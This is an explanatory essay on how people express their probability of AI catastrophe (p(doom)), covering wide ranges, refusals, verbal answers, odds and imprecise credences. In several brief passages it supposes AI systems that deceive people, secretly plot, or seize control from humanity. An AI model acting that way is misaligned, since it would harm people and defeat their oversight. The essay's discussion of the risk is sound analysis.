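# Wide ranges, refusals and verbal answers in place of a single probability of AI catastrophe

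## What is being asked, and what answers come back instead of one number?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. AI safety researchers ask one another for the number, podcast hosts ask their guests, and journalists ask the heads of AI companies. Many people answer with a single figure, such as 20 percent. Others give a range so wide that it seems to rule out very little, answer in words, or decline to answer.

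The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning with probabilities. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and by doom he meant the end of the world from any cause, not only AI. For more than a decade the term stayed mostly within that community and among AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI.

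A second burst of attention came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) quotes the post in *The problem with P(doom)* and calls the term "suddenly mainstream".

### Credence and frequency

A p(doom) is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, rather than a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can do the same for human extinction because it has never happened. The safety education site AISafety.info, in its explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, says one could instead count extinctions of other species or causes of mass death, but advises readers to treat the resulting rates with caution.

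So what does someone mean by 20 percent? The explainer uses a sports match as its analogy. Suppose two teams have never played each other, and a spectator thinks team A is 20 percent likely to win. That spectator might accept a bet against team A at odds of 4 to 1, risking 4 pounds to gain 1. With a credence of 20 percent the bet breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The number describes how the spectator weighs the two outcomes, and it needs no record of past matches. (The analogy only goes so far. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out, and Harford makes a similar point about forecasting: the usual test is to set a deadline and wait, which is not much use here.)

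These credences are also less stable than a single number implies. AISafety.info notes that a person's number may drift with whatever they are thinking about, even when they have learned nothing new.

Some people give two numbers. In 2024 Hinton gave over 50 percent as an independent impression and 10 to 20 percent as an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other informed people think. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier estimate in which its author assigned probabilities to eleven claims, for example that an unaligned superintelligence would spare humanity, and combined them into an "inside view" of about 37.5 percent. That seemed far too high to the author, who adjusted it for possible biases and factors outside the model and arrived at 3.38 percent, about one eleventh of the first figure.

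### Which event, by when, and on what conditions?

Someone who asks "What's your p(doom)?" has usually not said what would count as doom. Herb Scribner notes in an Axios explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In the LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)*, Nathan Barnard imagines two people who have the same p(doom) but expect very different outcomes. One expects machines to kill humans and use their atoms, while the other expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and everyone may even live very well, but humanity misses out on nearly all the value its future could have held.

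Speakers also differ on which causes count. Some include only disasters in which an AI system pursues goals of its own, while others add disasters in which people misuse AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) first had to explain that he would use "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI, although the term normally covers other causes too.

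When people mean different events by "doom", they can seem to disagree when they agree, or to agree when they disagree. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) gave a hypothetical example. Alice reports a p(doom) of 90 percent, meaning the chance that humanity loses power. Bob reports 5 percent, meaning the chance that everyone dies. Both consider a loss of power very likely, and neither is especially worried about extinction. Alice leaves the conversation believing that Bob sees little danger of losing power, when he expects it and has decided to accept it.

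The time period people have in mind varies as much as the event. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among the periods people mean, and says the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means at any time in the future. Hubinger gave a period, but the CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, left it out.

Questions about catastrophe also differ in what they assume. A conditional probability is the probability of an event if something else is true. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and a person who doubts that anyone will build it soon could give very different answers to "How likely is catastrophe?" and "How likely is catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence?" Conditions can also concern human behaviour. Scribner reproduces a chart from a survey by MIT and the University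 of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent if the industry continues on its current path. The "catastrophic harm" in that estimate need not mean anything close to extinction.

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. Ines, a researcher, thinks there is a 25 percent chance that some company builds superintelligence by the end of 2036. If one does, she puts the chance that an existential catastrophe eventually follows at 50 percent. Many of the catastrophes she has in mind are slow, or leave people alive under machines they no longer control, so she sees only a 40 percent chance that such a catastrophe, if it comes, will have killed everyone by the end of 2036. She thinks weaker AI could not cause an existential catastrophe.

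A journalist asks Ines how likely it is that AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2036. She multiplies 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 and answers 5 percent. The next day a colleague asks how likely an existential catastrophe is, supposing that someone builds superintelligence by the end of 2036. She answers 50 percent. Both answers are truthful, and she has not changed her mind. If the colleague had instead asked how likely it is that someone builds superintelligence by then and an existential catastrophe follows, she would have said 12.5 percent. A reader who saw only "Ines: 5%" in one article and "Ines: 50%" in another might reasonably conclude that she had become much more worried.

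Real surveys show a milder version of the effect. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, keeps a list of p(doom) values. Its entry for machine learning researchers in 2023 gives a median of 5 to 10 percent, depending on question design. A chart on Simon Fraser University's website, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, includes a caution that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom differ between estimates.

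Some gaps between estimates, though, reflect real disagreement about what will happen rather than differences in wording. Harford describes a new project called AIRO, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems as forecasters. These systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10 percent. If everyone has died by 2036, then a billion people have died by 2050, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure must give more than 10 percent to the event that AIRO puts below 5 percent. The different definitions therefore make the gap look smaller than it is.

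### The answers that are not one number

Many researchers give a point estimate, which is a single number. Bengio said around 20 percent in 2023, and the philosopher Toby Ord has said 10 percent. Scribner reports 99.99 percent from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and the title of the forum post gives 17.42 percent. These people all faced the same vague question and had no past cases to count, so those who answer in some other way have chosen not to give one number. Their answers come in four main kinds.

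Some people answer with a wide range. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave 5 to 50 percent in an interview in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom. Jan Leike, now an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave 10 to 90 percent in 2023. There is no agreed threshold for calling a range wide, but converting the bounds to odds helps show how far apart they are. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent runs from 1:9 to 1:4, so the odds at the top are a little over twice those at the bottom, and for most purposes the answer works like a rounded point estimate. The top odds are 19 times the bottom odds in Aaronson's range and 81 times in Leike's.

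Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is another kind of answer, a one-sided bound, which gives only a floor or only a ceiling. Someone who privately thinks the chance is 12 percent could say "more than 10 percent", and so could someone who thinks it is 80 percent, but someone who thinks it is 2 percent could not honestly say it. People who consider the danger slight commonly give a ceiling, usually "less than 1 percent".

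A refusal is an explicit decision not to give a probability when asked for one. People who refuse most thoroughly also reject the question itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells people not to use p(doom) at all, advice discussed in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. His book's title shows that someone can refuse to give a number and still have a very definite opinion. King also avoids the term, but his objection is narrower. With listeners who understand probability, he recommends describing exactly which class of future events he and they are discussing. Someone could follow that advice and still give a probability for each class.

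The last kind, the verbal answer, replaces the number with a word or phrase. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the probability was "big enough to take seriously". According to Scribner, Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any guess a wild one but thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which compares two probabilities without giving either. People who give verbal answers may still have quite specific numbers in mind. AISafety.info recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, first answered that she was an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent.

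Reporting can also turn one kind of answer into another. Hubinger had given a floor of 10 percent. The day after his post, Scribner wrote up the warnings from Anthropic's researchers and opened with a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within a decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion.

The common answer "50 percent" or "fifty-fifty" may not be a point estimate, because people sometimes say it when they mean that they do not know. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, comes close to this in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent, but adds that he claims no precision and uses the figure to highlight how many fundamental debates remain unresolved.

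Ignorance alone does not imply a probability of 50 percent. A person with no idea which day of the week a stranger was born on should give Tuesday a chance of 1 in 7. With AI, the result depends on how one divides up the possible futures. Giving equal shares to "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" yields 50 percent. Giving equal shares to extinction, survival without control and survival with control yields 67 percent for existential catastrophe, because the first two both count as one. Irving's figure rests on more than ignorance, since he goes on to argue that the odds really are comparable to a coin flip. But a table with only "50%" beside his name would not show whether he had found the arguments evenly balanced or had found no way to weigh them.

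## What do researchers mean by a range as wide as 10 to 90 percent?

The best-known wide range comes from an August 2023 podcast by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people who want to work on global problems. The guest, Jan Leike, then worked at OpenAI on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked for Leike's p(doom), the chance of "a very bad outcome from AI" in Wiblin's words, and whether it had gone up or down over the past year.

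Leike didn't think it was very useful to ask for a probability of AI catastrophe. He said his answer would depend much more on his current mood than on any property of the world. He thought the future could go really well or really badly, and that people, including individual researchers, still had a lot of influence over which. An accurate probability would also require adding up a large number of possible scenarios, and he doubted that doing so would help. He thought it was more important to ask how much people can improve the outlook, and how.

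Wiblin then gave his own guess of more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent, though he hadn't spent much time narrowing it down. He said that a chance above 10 percent made it extremely important to lower the number, and that a chance below 90 percent meant there was still hope. Within that range, the exact figure would hardly change what he did from day to day, so he was happy not to be more precise. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too," and went back to explaining why he was optimistic.

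Wiblin suggested the range, and Leike accepted it with a "probably" moments after questioning the point of asking. In the same conversation, Leike said his team's approach to alignment was pretty likely to work. It would be odd to take the upper bound as a sign that he considered doom nearly certain, though someone can think the approach will work and still expect a catastrophe, for instance because another company ignores the research.

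What was the 90 percent doing there, then? A speaker who says "10 to 90 percent" could have any of these longer answers in mind (all of them invented):

- "If you're below 10 percent or above 90, I think you're overconfident."
- "It's 10 percent if you mean that everyone dies, and 90 if you count any permanent loss of control."
- "It's 10 percent if governments slow things down, and 90 if they don't."
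- "I'd say 40 percent today, but with more thought I could end up anywhere from 10 to 90."
- "I don't know. Maybe it's 10 percent, maybe it's 90."
- "I'd do the same work at 10 percent as at 90, so I've never narrowed it down."

Wiblin's explanation comes closest to the last of these. It is about decisions, so it depends on who is making them. Someone who interviews people about AI risk or does alignment research would presumably keep doing that work at either end of the range. But a minister deciding whether to ban the training of more powerful AI might want to know which end was closer to the truth.

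### Limits on reasonable confidence

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later joined the US AI Safety Institute, expressed the attitude behind the "overconfident" answer in a 2023 online discussion about AI takeover, meaning AI systems seizing control from people. He wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be. He didn't have much sympathy for people who were confident that the risk was real and hard to fix, or for people who were confident of the opposite. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had put figures on a similar attitude in 2022 by objecting to odds of takeover below 10 or above 90 percent.

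A speaker who gives a range of this kind is describing what the arguments and evidence can support, without saying what they personally believe. Christiano also gave his own estimate, a 22 percent chance of takeover, assuming that people make realistic efforts to avoid it. He could consistently believe that and think that well-informed people could reasonably say 12 or 70 percent. It makes sense to ask such a speaker for a best guess too, since they may well have one.

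The range also rules out more than many listeners probably realize. Public lists give Eliezer Yudkowsky's p(doom) as above 95 percent and Yann LeCun's as below 0.01 percent, and a speaker who treats 10 and 90 percent as the limits of reasonable confidence thinks both are wrong. The speaker may also disagree with much of the AI field. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years, so at least half of the answers were 5 percent or lower. If the speaker means roughly the same event, "10 to 90 percent" implies that at least half of those researchers are too confident that things will turn out fine.

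The choice of limits is the weak point. Nobody seems to have derived 10 and 90 percent from anything, and 5 and 95 might express the same attitude. The limits also depend on how well the speaker judges the arguments. Christiano said that arguments for takeover as a very strong default had not persuaded him so far. Someone who finds such an argument convincing has no reason to stay below 90 percent just because Christiano is unsure.

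### One speaker, several questions

Christiano made his objection to confident estimates in a reply to someone who had given 95 percent. That person then explained that the figure applied only if the policies and voluntary measures people tried turned out to be insufficient, which is a much weaker claim than a 95 percent chance of takeover.

Christiano's estimates also varied widely with the conditions he assumed. At first he gave a 50 percent chance of takeover with no policy effort to avoid it, compared with his 22 percent with realistic efforts. He then restated this for takeover by AI systems that humans had built, giving 15 percent overall and 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it. If nobody tried indefinitely, and nothing else went wrong, he thought takeover might be 80 to 90 percent likely. A journalist could report all this as "15 to 90 percent", although Christiano was answering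 several different questions.

Even these conditions were hard to make precise. Companies want to sell products that work, so they have reasons to prevent takeover whether or not any government makes them, and it is unclear whether that counts as effort. Christiano thought that the idea of a world with "no effort" might not be fully coherent, and that the answer depended a lot on exactly what the phrase meant.

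Leike's remark about adding up scenarios concerns the same problem. To get a single number, a researcher has to estimate how likely each scenario is and the chance of catastrophe within it, multiply the two, and add up the results. The researcher may have reasonable guesses about the chance of catastrophe in each scenario but almost no idea how likely the scenarios are. Reporting the lowest and highest of those guesses is one way to avoid estimating the likelihood of each scenario, which seems like making things up.

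Differences in definition can widen a range as much as differences in conditions can. Scott Aaronson gave 5 to 50 percent in October 2026, depending on the definition of doom, and was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Presumably the higher figure goes with a broad definition and the lower one with a much narrower one. In that case the two figures are estimates of different events, and Aaronson may be as sure of each as someone who gives a single number. Research on AI might not narrow the range, but an interviewer could narrow it immediately by specifying what counts as doom.

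Aaronson had been more reluctant a few years earlier. When Filan (2023) interviewed him on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Aaronson said that after 25 years in quantum computing theory he still couldn't predict what people would discover there a few years ahead, so he didn't see how he could predict the effect of AI on civilisation over a century. He liked to tell people who asked him for forecasts that if he were good at forecasting he would be a multi-billionaire investor and not a professor. He complained that they just wanted a number and weren't interested in his considerations and explanations.

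Aaronson was willing to talk about conditions, though. He agreed that humanity sounded doomed if AI jumped abruptly from the systems of 2023 to ones that secretly plot against people and wait for their moment. He found it more plausible that the ability to deceive would develop gradually, so that AI systems would at first deceive people badly and researchers could learn from those attempts. He compared the deceptive skill of the GPT models of the day to a preschooler's. Any single p(doom) he gave then would have depended heavily on how likely he thought the abrupt jump was, which he didn't state.

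### Plain ignorance

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave the same two numbers as Aaronson but meant something quite different by them. They come from a questionnaire about AI risk that he answered in 2011, in which he was asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done AI".

Legg began with definitions, much as Aaronson later did. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and technology would likely play a part, but that it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of something like human-level AI or within a million years. For the one-year period, he answered, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

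Legg settled what he meant before he gave any numbers, so the definition can't explain the gap between them. Ignorance is a much better explanation. "Maybe 5, maybe 50" doesn't set firm bounds, and he might not have objected to 3 or 60. Legg was also assuming that people had done AI badly and considering about a year after its arrival, so "5 to 50 percent" isn't his overall estimate of AI risk, let alone his current one.

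In the same questionnaire, he did give single probabilities for the arrival of human-level AI: 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Although he couldn't say within a factor of ten how big the danger from AI was, he called it his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and thought that work on the risks needed much more money.

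Fifteen years later, some researchers make the same admission when they give a single number. Geoffrey Hinton recently told the BBC that 10 percent was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", a remark that Harford quotes with approval. Geoffrey Irving likewise presents his estimate of 50 percent, which assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, as his personal uncertainty.

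Irving can explain why he is so uncertain, unlike someone who has never looked into the matter. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, he described the leading companies' plan as he understands it, which is to train models to have a generally good character, have models help supervise models as they get stronger, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will, because all the evidence so far comes from models that are not superintelligent. He expects some kind of "phase shift" when AI passes human level, and he doesn't know whether good behaviour will survive it.

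Irving's example was Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022. Researchers had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist replies. After they trained it on poetry as well, it still behaved on factual questions but readily wrote horrible racist poems. This is one small case from an old model, and Irving accepts that better models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably, but he thinks people now count on this too much.

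Informed people can also disagree about this for years. Irving said that he and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, had sketched the issue on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well when scaled up. Irving remains more distrustful, and writes in his essay that he doesn't expect the most fundamental disagreements to end until it is too late to change course.

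Irving could probably have said "10 to 90 percent" and meant much the same thing. Saying 50 made it clear that he leans neither way, but he then had to explain that he wasn't claiming precision. The assumption about superintelligence also matters less for him than for someone who doubts that anyone will build it, since he expects it in roughly two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20.

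A person can also use a range to describe where their view might settle, which isn't quite the same as ignorance. Wiblin hadn't tried very hard to work out his number, so he might reasonably have expected more thought to move it, and he could have used the range to show how far. Irving has thought about AI safety for almost a decade and doesn't expect the main questions to be resolved in time, so it would be strange for him to promise that his view will settle soon. Leike's comment about his mood suggests that his number might keep moving up and down without his learning anything, in which case a range could cover his good and bad days.

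### How wide is the range?

Odds are often a better guide than percentages to how much a range leaves open, because evidence changes odds in a simple way. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a person's new odds are the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

Suppose someone starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1:9, and then learns four independent facts, each three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The odds rise to 3:9, 9:9, 27:9 and then 81:9, or 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent. Four moderately strong pieces of evidence are therefore enough to move someone from Leike's lower bound to his upper bound, an 81-fold increase in the odds.

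A range of 0.1 to 10 percent is wider than Leike's when measured in odds, although it looks far more precise because it covers less than 10 percentage points, compared with 80 for Leike's. Its odds run from 1:999 to 1:9, a 111-fold difference. The same four facts would move someone from 0.1 percent only to about 7.5 percent.

The table compares several ranges this way. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave 70 to 80 percent in 2025. Roman Yampolskiy's range, 99.9 to 99.999999 percent, is the most extreme.

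| Range | Given by | Percentage points covered | Odds at each end | Top odds divided by bottom odds | Top probability divided by bottom probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | Kokotajlo | 10 | 7:3 and 4:1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 5–50% | Legg, Aaronson | 45 | 1:19 and 1:1 | 19 | 10 |
| 10–90% | Wiblin, Leike | 80 | 1:9 and 9:1 | 81 | 9 |
| 0.1–10% | (invented) | 9.9 | 1:999 and 1:9 | 111 | 100 |
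| 99.9–99.999999% | Yampolskiy | 0.1 | 999:1 and 99,999,999:1 | about 100,000 | 1.001 |

Yampolskiy's range covers a tenth of a percentage point, but humanity has one chance in a thousand at its lower end and one in a hundred million at its upper end. Only a great deal of evidence would justify moving from one to the other. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much lower range of 0 to 10 percent in July 2025. Taken literally, this range is infinitely wide in odds, because no amount of evidence can move someone who starts at exactly zero. He presumably meant something like "small, and no more than 10 percent".

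For some purposes, probability is a better measure than odds. The expected number of deaths, for example, rises in proportion to the probability, which is why the table has a last column. By that measure, the two ends of Yampolskiy's range are practically identical, while Leike's differ by a factor of nine and those of the 0.1 to 10 percent range differ by a factor of 100. A person with the 0.1 to 10 percent range could therefore have much more trouble deciding how much effort the risk deserves than a person with Leike's.

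### What a speaker has to add

A bare range, like a bare number, leaves out what event is being forecast and by when. Harford describes how Tetlock, the forecasting researcher, came to see that many experts' predictions were too vague for anyone to hold the experts to account. A warning that some country "may soon" face a currency crisis sounds authoritative but leaves both "crisis" and "soon" undefined. Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to something measurable and set a deadline. Wiblin did neither when he asked Leike about "a very bad outcome". Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" has no upper bound, but his post named both an event and a period. His claim is therefore clearer than Leike's, even though Leike gave both a lower and an upper bound.

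A range also needs an explanation of its width. If the bounds belong to different definitions or conditions, the speaker has to say which goes with which bound. If they mark the limits of reasonable confidence, the speaker needs to say so, and listeners would probably like a best guess too. A speaker who simply doesn't know can say that, preferably explaining what evidence would help. Such evidence could come before any world-ending catastrophe. AIRO, the project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters, also covers much smaller ones, starting at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People would survive to observe those, and Harford thinks we might well learn something from them about the larger risks.

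A researcher can explain a range this wide briefly. Leike told Wiblin that he worried much more about knowing precisely how aligned a system is than about making it more aligned. A researcher with the same worry might say (the figures here are invented), "The chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity by 2100 is 10 percent if companies learn to measure alignment reliably, and 90 percent if they don't. I don't know which is more likely." A listener who gives companies a two in three chance of learning this can calculate 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 90, or about 37 percent. A listener who gives them a one in ten chance gets 82 percent. The two then know to argue about whether companies can learn to measure alignment.

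## Should a wide range be reduced to one number?

If a speaker explains that the probability is 10 percent under one condition and 90 percent under another, a listener can weight each figure by how likely its condition is and arrive at a single number. Many people who work with probabilities think speakers can do this themselves, even when a range expresses only ignorance, because the possible probabilities can be averaged into one.

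Suppose that Priya thinks the chance of some event is between 10 and 90 percent, and finds every value in between equally plausible. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens. On average the ticket is worth £10 if the chance is 10 percent and £90 if it is 90 percent. For every value below 50 percent there is an equally plausible one just as far above it, so the ticket is worth £50 to her, as it would be if she knew that the chance was exactly 50 percent. She should therefore bet as if it were. (This assumes that she wants to win as much as possible on average and doesn't mind risk.)

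The average needn't be the midpoint. If Priya thought the chance was three times as likely to be below 50 percent as above it, and spread her belief evenly within each half, she would calculate 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 70 and bet as if the chance were 40 percent. The average also depends on what spreading belief evenly means. For a range of 0.1 to 10 percent, giving every percentage point the same weight yields about 5 percent, while giving every doubling of the odds the same weight yields about 2.2 percent. For a range of 10 to 90 percent, both methods yield 50 percent because the range is symmetrical around 50.

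### What the average loses

Priya would make the same single bet if she knew that the chance was 50 percent, but she would respond very differently to evidence. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a chance with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both average 50 percent, but Beta(1,1) spreads belief evenly over every chance from 0 to 100 percent, while Beta(50,50) puts about 95 percent of the belief between 40 and 60 percent.

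After one success, Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(2,1), and its average rises to about 67 percent. Beta(50,50) becomes Beta(51,50), with an average of only about 50.5 percent. Priya, who ruled out chances below 10 and above 90 percent, would move to about 61 percent after the same success. Ten successes in a row would take Beta(1,1) to 92 percent and Beta(50,50) to 55 percent. The Beta(50,50) credence is much more resilient, meaning its owner should expect new evidence or further thought to move it little.

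A catastrophe fits this model only loosely. A coin has a physical bias, and each toss gives some evidence about it. But nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence and count the disasters, and it isn't clear what Priya would mean if she said that the chance of catastrophe might "really" be 10 percent or 90. A comment on the EA Forum's *Credal resilience* page makes the same point, that resilience is easy to describe for a repeated random process but its most important uses involve one-off events.

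Priya can still describe how far her credence might move. She might think a month of study would take it to either 10 or 90 percent. Her present credence then has to equal the average of those two, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to reach each. If she says 50 percent today, she must consider them equally likely, and if she says 20 percent, she must give herself only a one in eight chance of ending up at 90, because 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 90 = 20. The same range of future credences is therefore compatible with a best guess almost anywhere inside it.

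Resilience matters most when there is still time to learn more before acting. If a month of study might move Priya's probability from 50 percent to 10 or 90, she has a good reason to study before making an expensive decision. If the month would only move it to 49 or 51, she may as well decide now.

### Stating the guess and its resilience

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends reporting a single number along with how unsure you are of it. Someone whose best guess is 0.37 should say 0.37, rather than "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely", even if they are very unsure. They should then add, for instance, that with another hour's thought they would expect to go up or down by a factor of 2. They can also estimate what a better forecaster would say. For example, a person might give a 12 percent chance of famine in South Sudan this year,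 and add that they are 95 percent sure the typical superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) would say between 0 and 45 percent.

Lewis worries that rounding loses information. Rounding 12 percent down to 10 shrinks the estimate by a sixth, and that error carries into every calculation that uses it. He also cites studies of forecasters' records, in which rounding forecasts into seven bins made everyone's scores significantly worse, including those of mediocre forecasters. Superforecasters lost accuracy even when the researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10 percent.

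These studies are decent evidence that people who feel they are only guessing can still know more than a vague answer conveys. But the forecasts were about events whose outcomes were later known. Nobody has a track record on existential catastrophes, and nobody knows whether the second digit of a p(doom) contains any information.

A researcher following this advice might replace "10 to 90 percent" with "40 percent, but I'd expect another month's work on the question to move my estimate about 20 points up or down". The second answer is much more informative, if the researcher has a best guess to report.

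### When the evidence supports no single number

Some philosophers think that a perfectly reasonable person may have no best guess. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, disagrees but gives an example of their view. A stranger on the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such bags, and no obvious symmetry between the possible objects. Anyone who gave a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54 percent, would seem to be claiming more than anybody could know.

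The alternative is an imprecise credence, a state of belief better represented by a set of probabilities than by any single one. Philosophers often picture the set as a committee. One member gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance, another gives it 90 percent, and others give it probabilities in between. The person believes whatever all the members agree on, for example that catastrophe is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice. The members disagree about whether catastrophe is more likely than a coin landing heads, so the person has no opinion on that.

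Priya could take an average because she spread her belief evenly over the range. A person with an imprecise credence is like the committee, which has no chair and gives its members no voting weights. They haven't spread their belief over the range in any way, so they have no weights, not even equal ones, with which to take an average.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that thin or unspecific evidence calls for a range of probabilities. He distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is the direction it points, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in half of a hundred tosses should give heads 50 percent on the next toss. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias also has no more reason to expect heads than tails, so a single probability would again be 50 percent. Joyce would represent the tested coin by 50 percent alone and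 the unknown coin by every probability from 0 to 100 percent. In his view, giving the unknown coin exactly 50 percent treats a lack of evidence as if it were evidence.

A defender of single numbers can reply that resilience already captures this difference, since one toss would move the credence about the unknown coin much further. That is true, but resilience can't justify a common preference that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". With single probabilities, the first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies that blue is more likely than red. A set of probabilities in which the chance of blue runs from 0 to two-thirds allows both preferences,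 because each favors a known chance over an unknown one. However, people may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown mix, which would explain their choices without imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also covers this explanation.

Sets of probabilities are also awkward to update, because Bayes' rule applies to each probability separately. Suppose a new fact is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, and that this ratio is the same for every probability in the set. All the odds then triple, so the ratio between the highest and lowest odds stays the same. A range of 0 to 100 percent would not change at all. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and some conclude that nobody should start from a range that includes everything.

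### A fair coin that becomes uncertain

The philosopher Roger White devised a puzzle that makes imprecise credences look even stranger. It works with any claim, so suppose Omar's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 is 10 to 90 percent. A friend who knows the truth paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe", on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. Omar can read the words but can't tell which side is heads. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "catastrophe" facing up.

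Before the toss, Omar gave heads a 50 percent chance. Now he knows that the coin landed heads if a catastrophe is coming and tails if it isn't, so his credence in heads has to match his credence in catastrophe and has spread from 50 percent to a range of 10 to 90 percent. Philosophers call this dilation. If "no catastrophe" had landed facing up, his credence in heads would have spread to the same range.

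White finds this absurd. Omar has learned nothing that seems to bear on how a fair coin landed, and he knew before looking that his credence would spread whatever he saw. According to a principle called Reflection, people who know what they will believe after learning more should believe it already. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. If so, supporters of imprecise credences need either a compelling reason to reject Reflection or to admit that the rational credences in White's case are precise.

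Supporters reply that the final range doesn't show how each committee member's probability changes. The member who gives catastrophe 10 percent will give heads 10 percent if the coin lands with "catastrophe" facing up, and 90 percent if it lands with "no catastrophe" facing up. Those average 50 percent, so this member obeys Reflection, and so does every other. The range is the same whichever label lands facing up, but the members' order within it is reversed.

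This seems a good defence against the charge of inconsistency, but dilation can still cost money. Suppose Omar can win £15 if the coin landed heads or lose £10 if it landed tails. Before looking at the coin, he values that bet at £2.50. Afterwards its value runs from minus £7.50 to plus £12.50, depending on which committee member values it. If he accepts only bets that every member likes, he will turn it down. Knowing this in advance, he would pay up to £2.50 not to look at the coin.

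### Two bets that together cannot lose

Elga uses betting to argue that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. His argument needs two bets, which somebody offers one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses £10 if the event happens and wins £15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins £15 if the event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't.

The person knows from the start that both offers are coming, learns nothing between them, and cares only about money. His own example uses a range of 10 to 80 percent for rain, but 10 to 90 works just as well.

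| Probability of the event | Average gain from A | Average gain from B | Gain from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +£12.50 | −£7.50 | +£5 |
| 50% | +£2.50 | +£2.50 | +£5 |
| 90% | −£7.50 | +£12.50 | +£5 |

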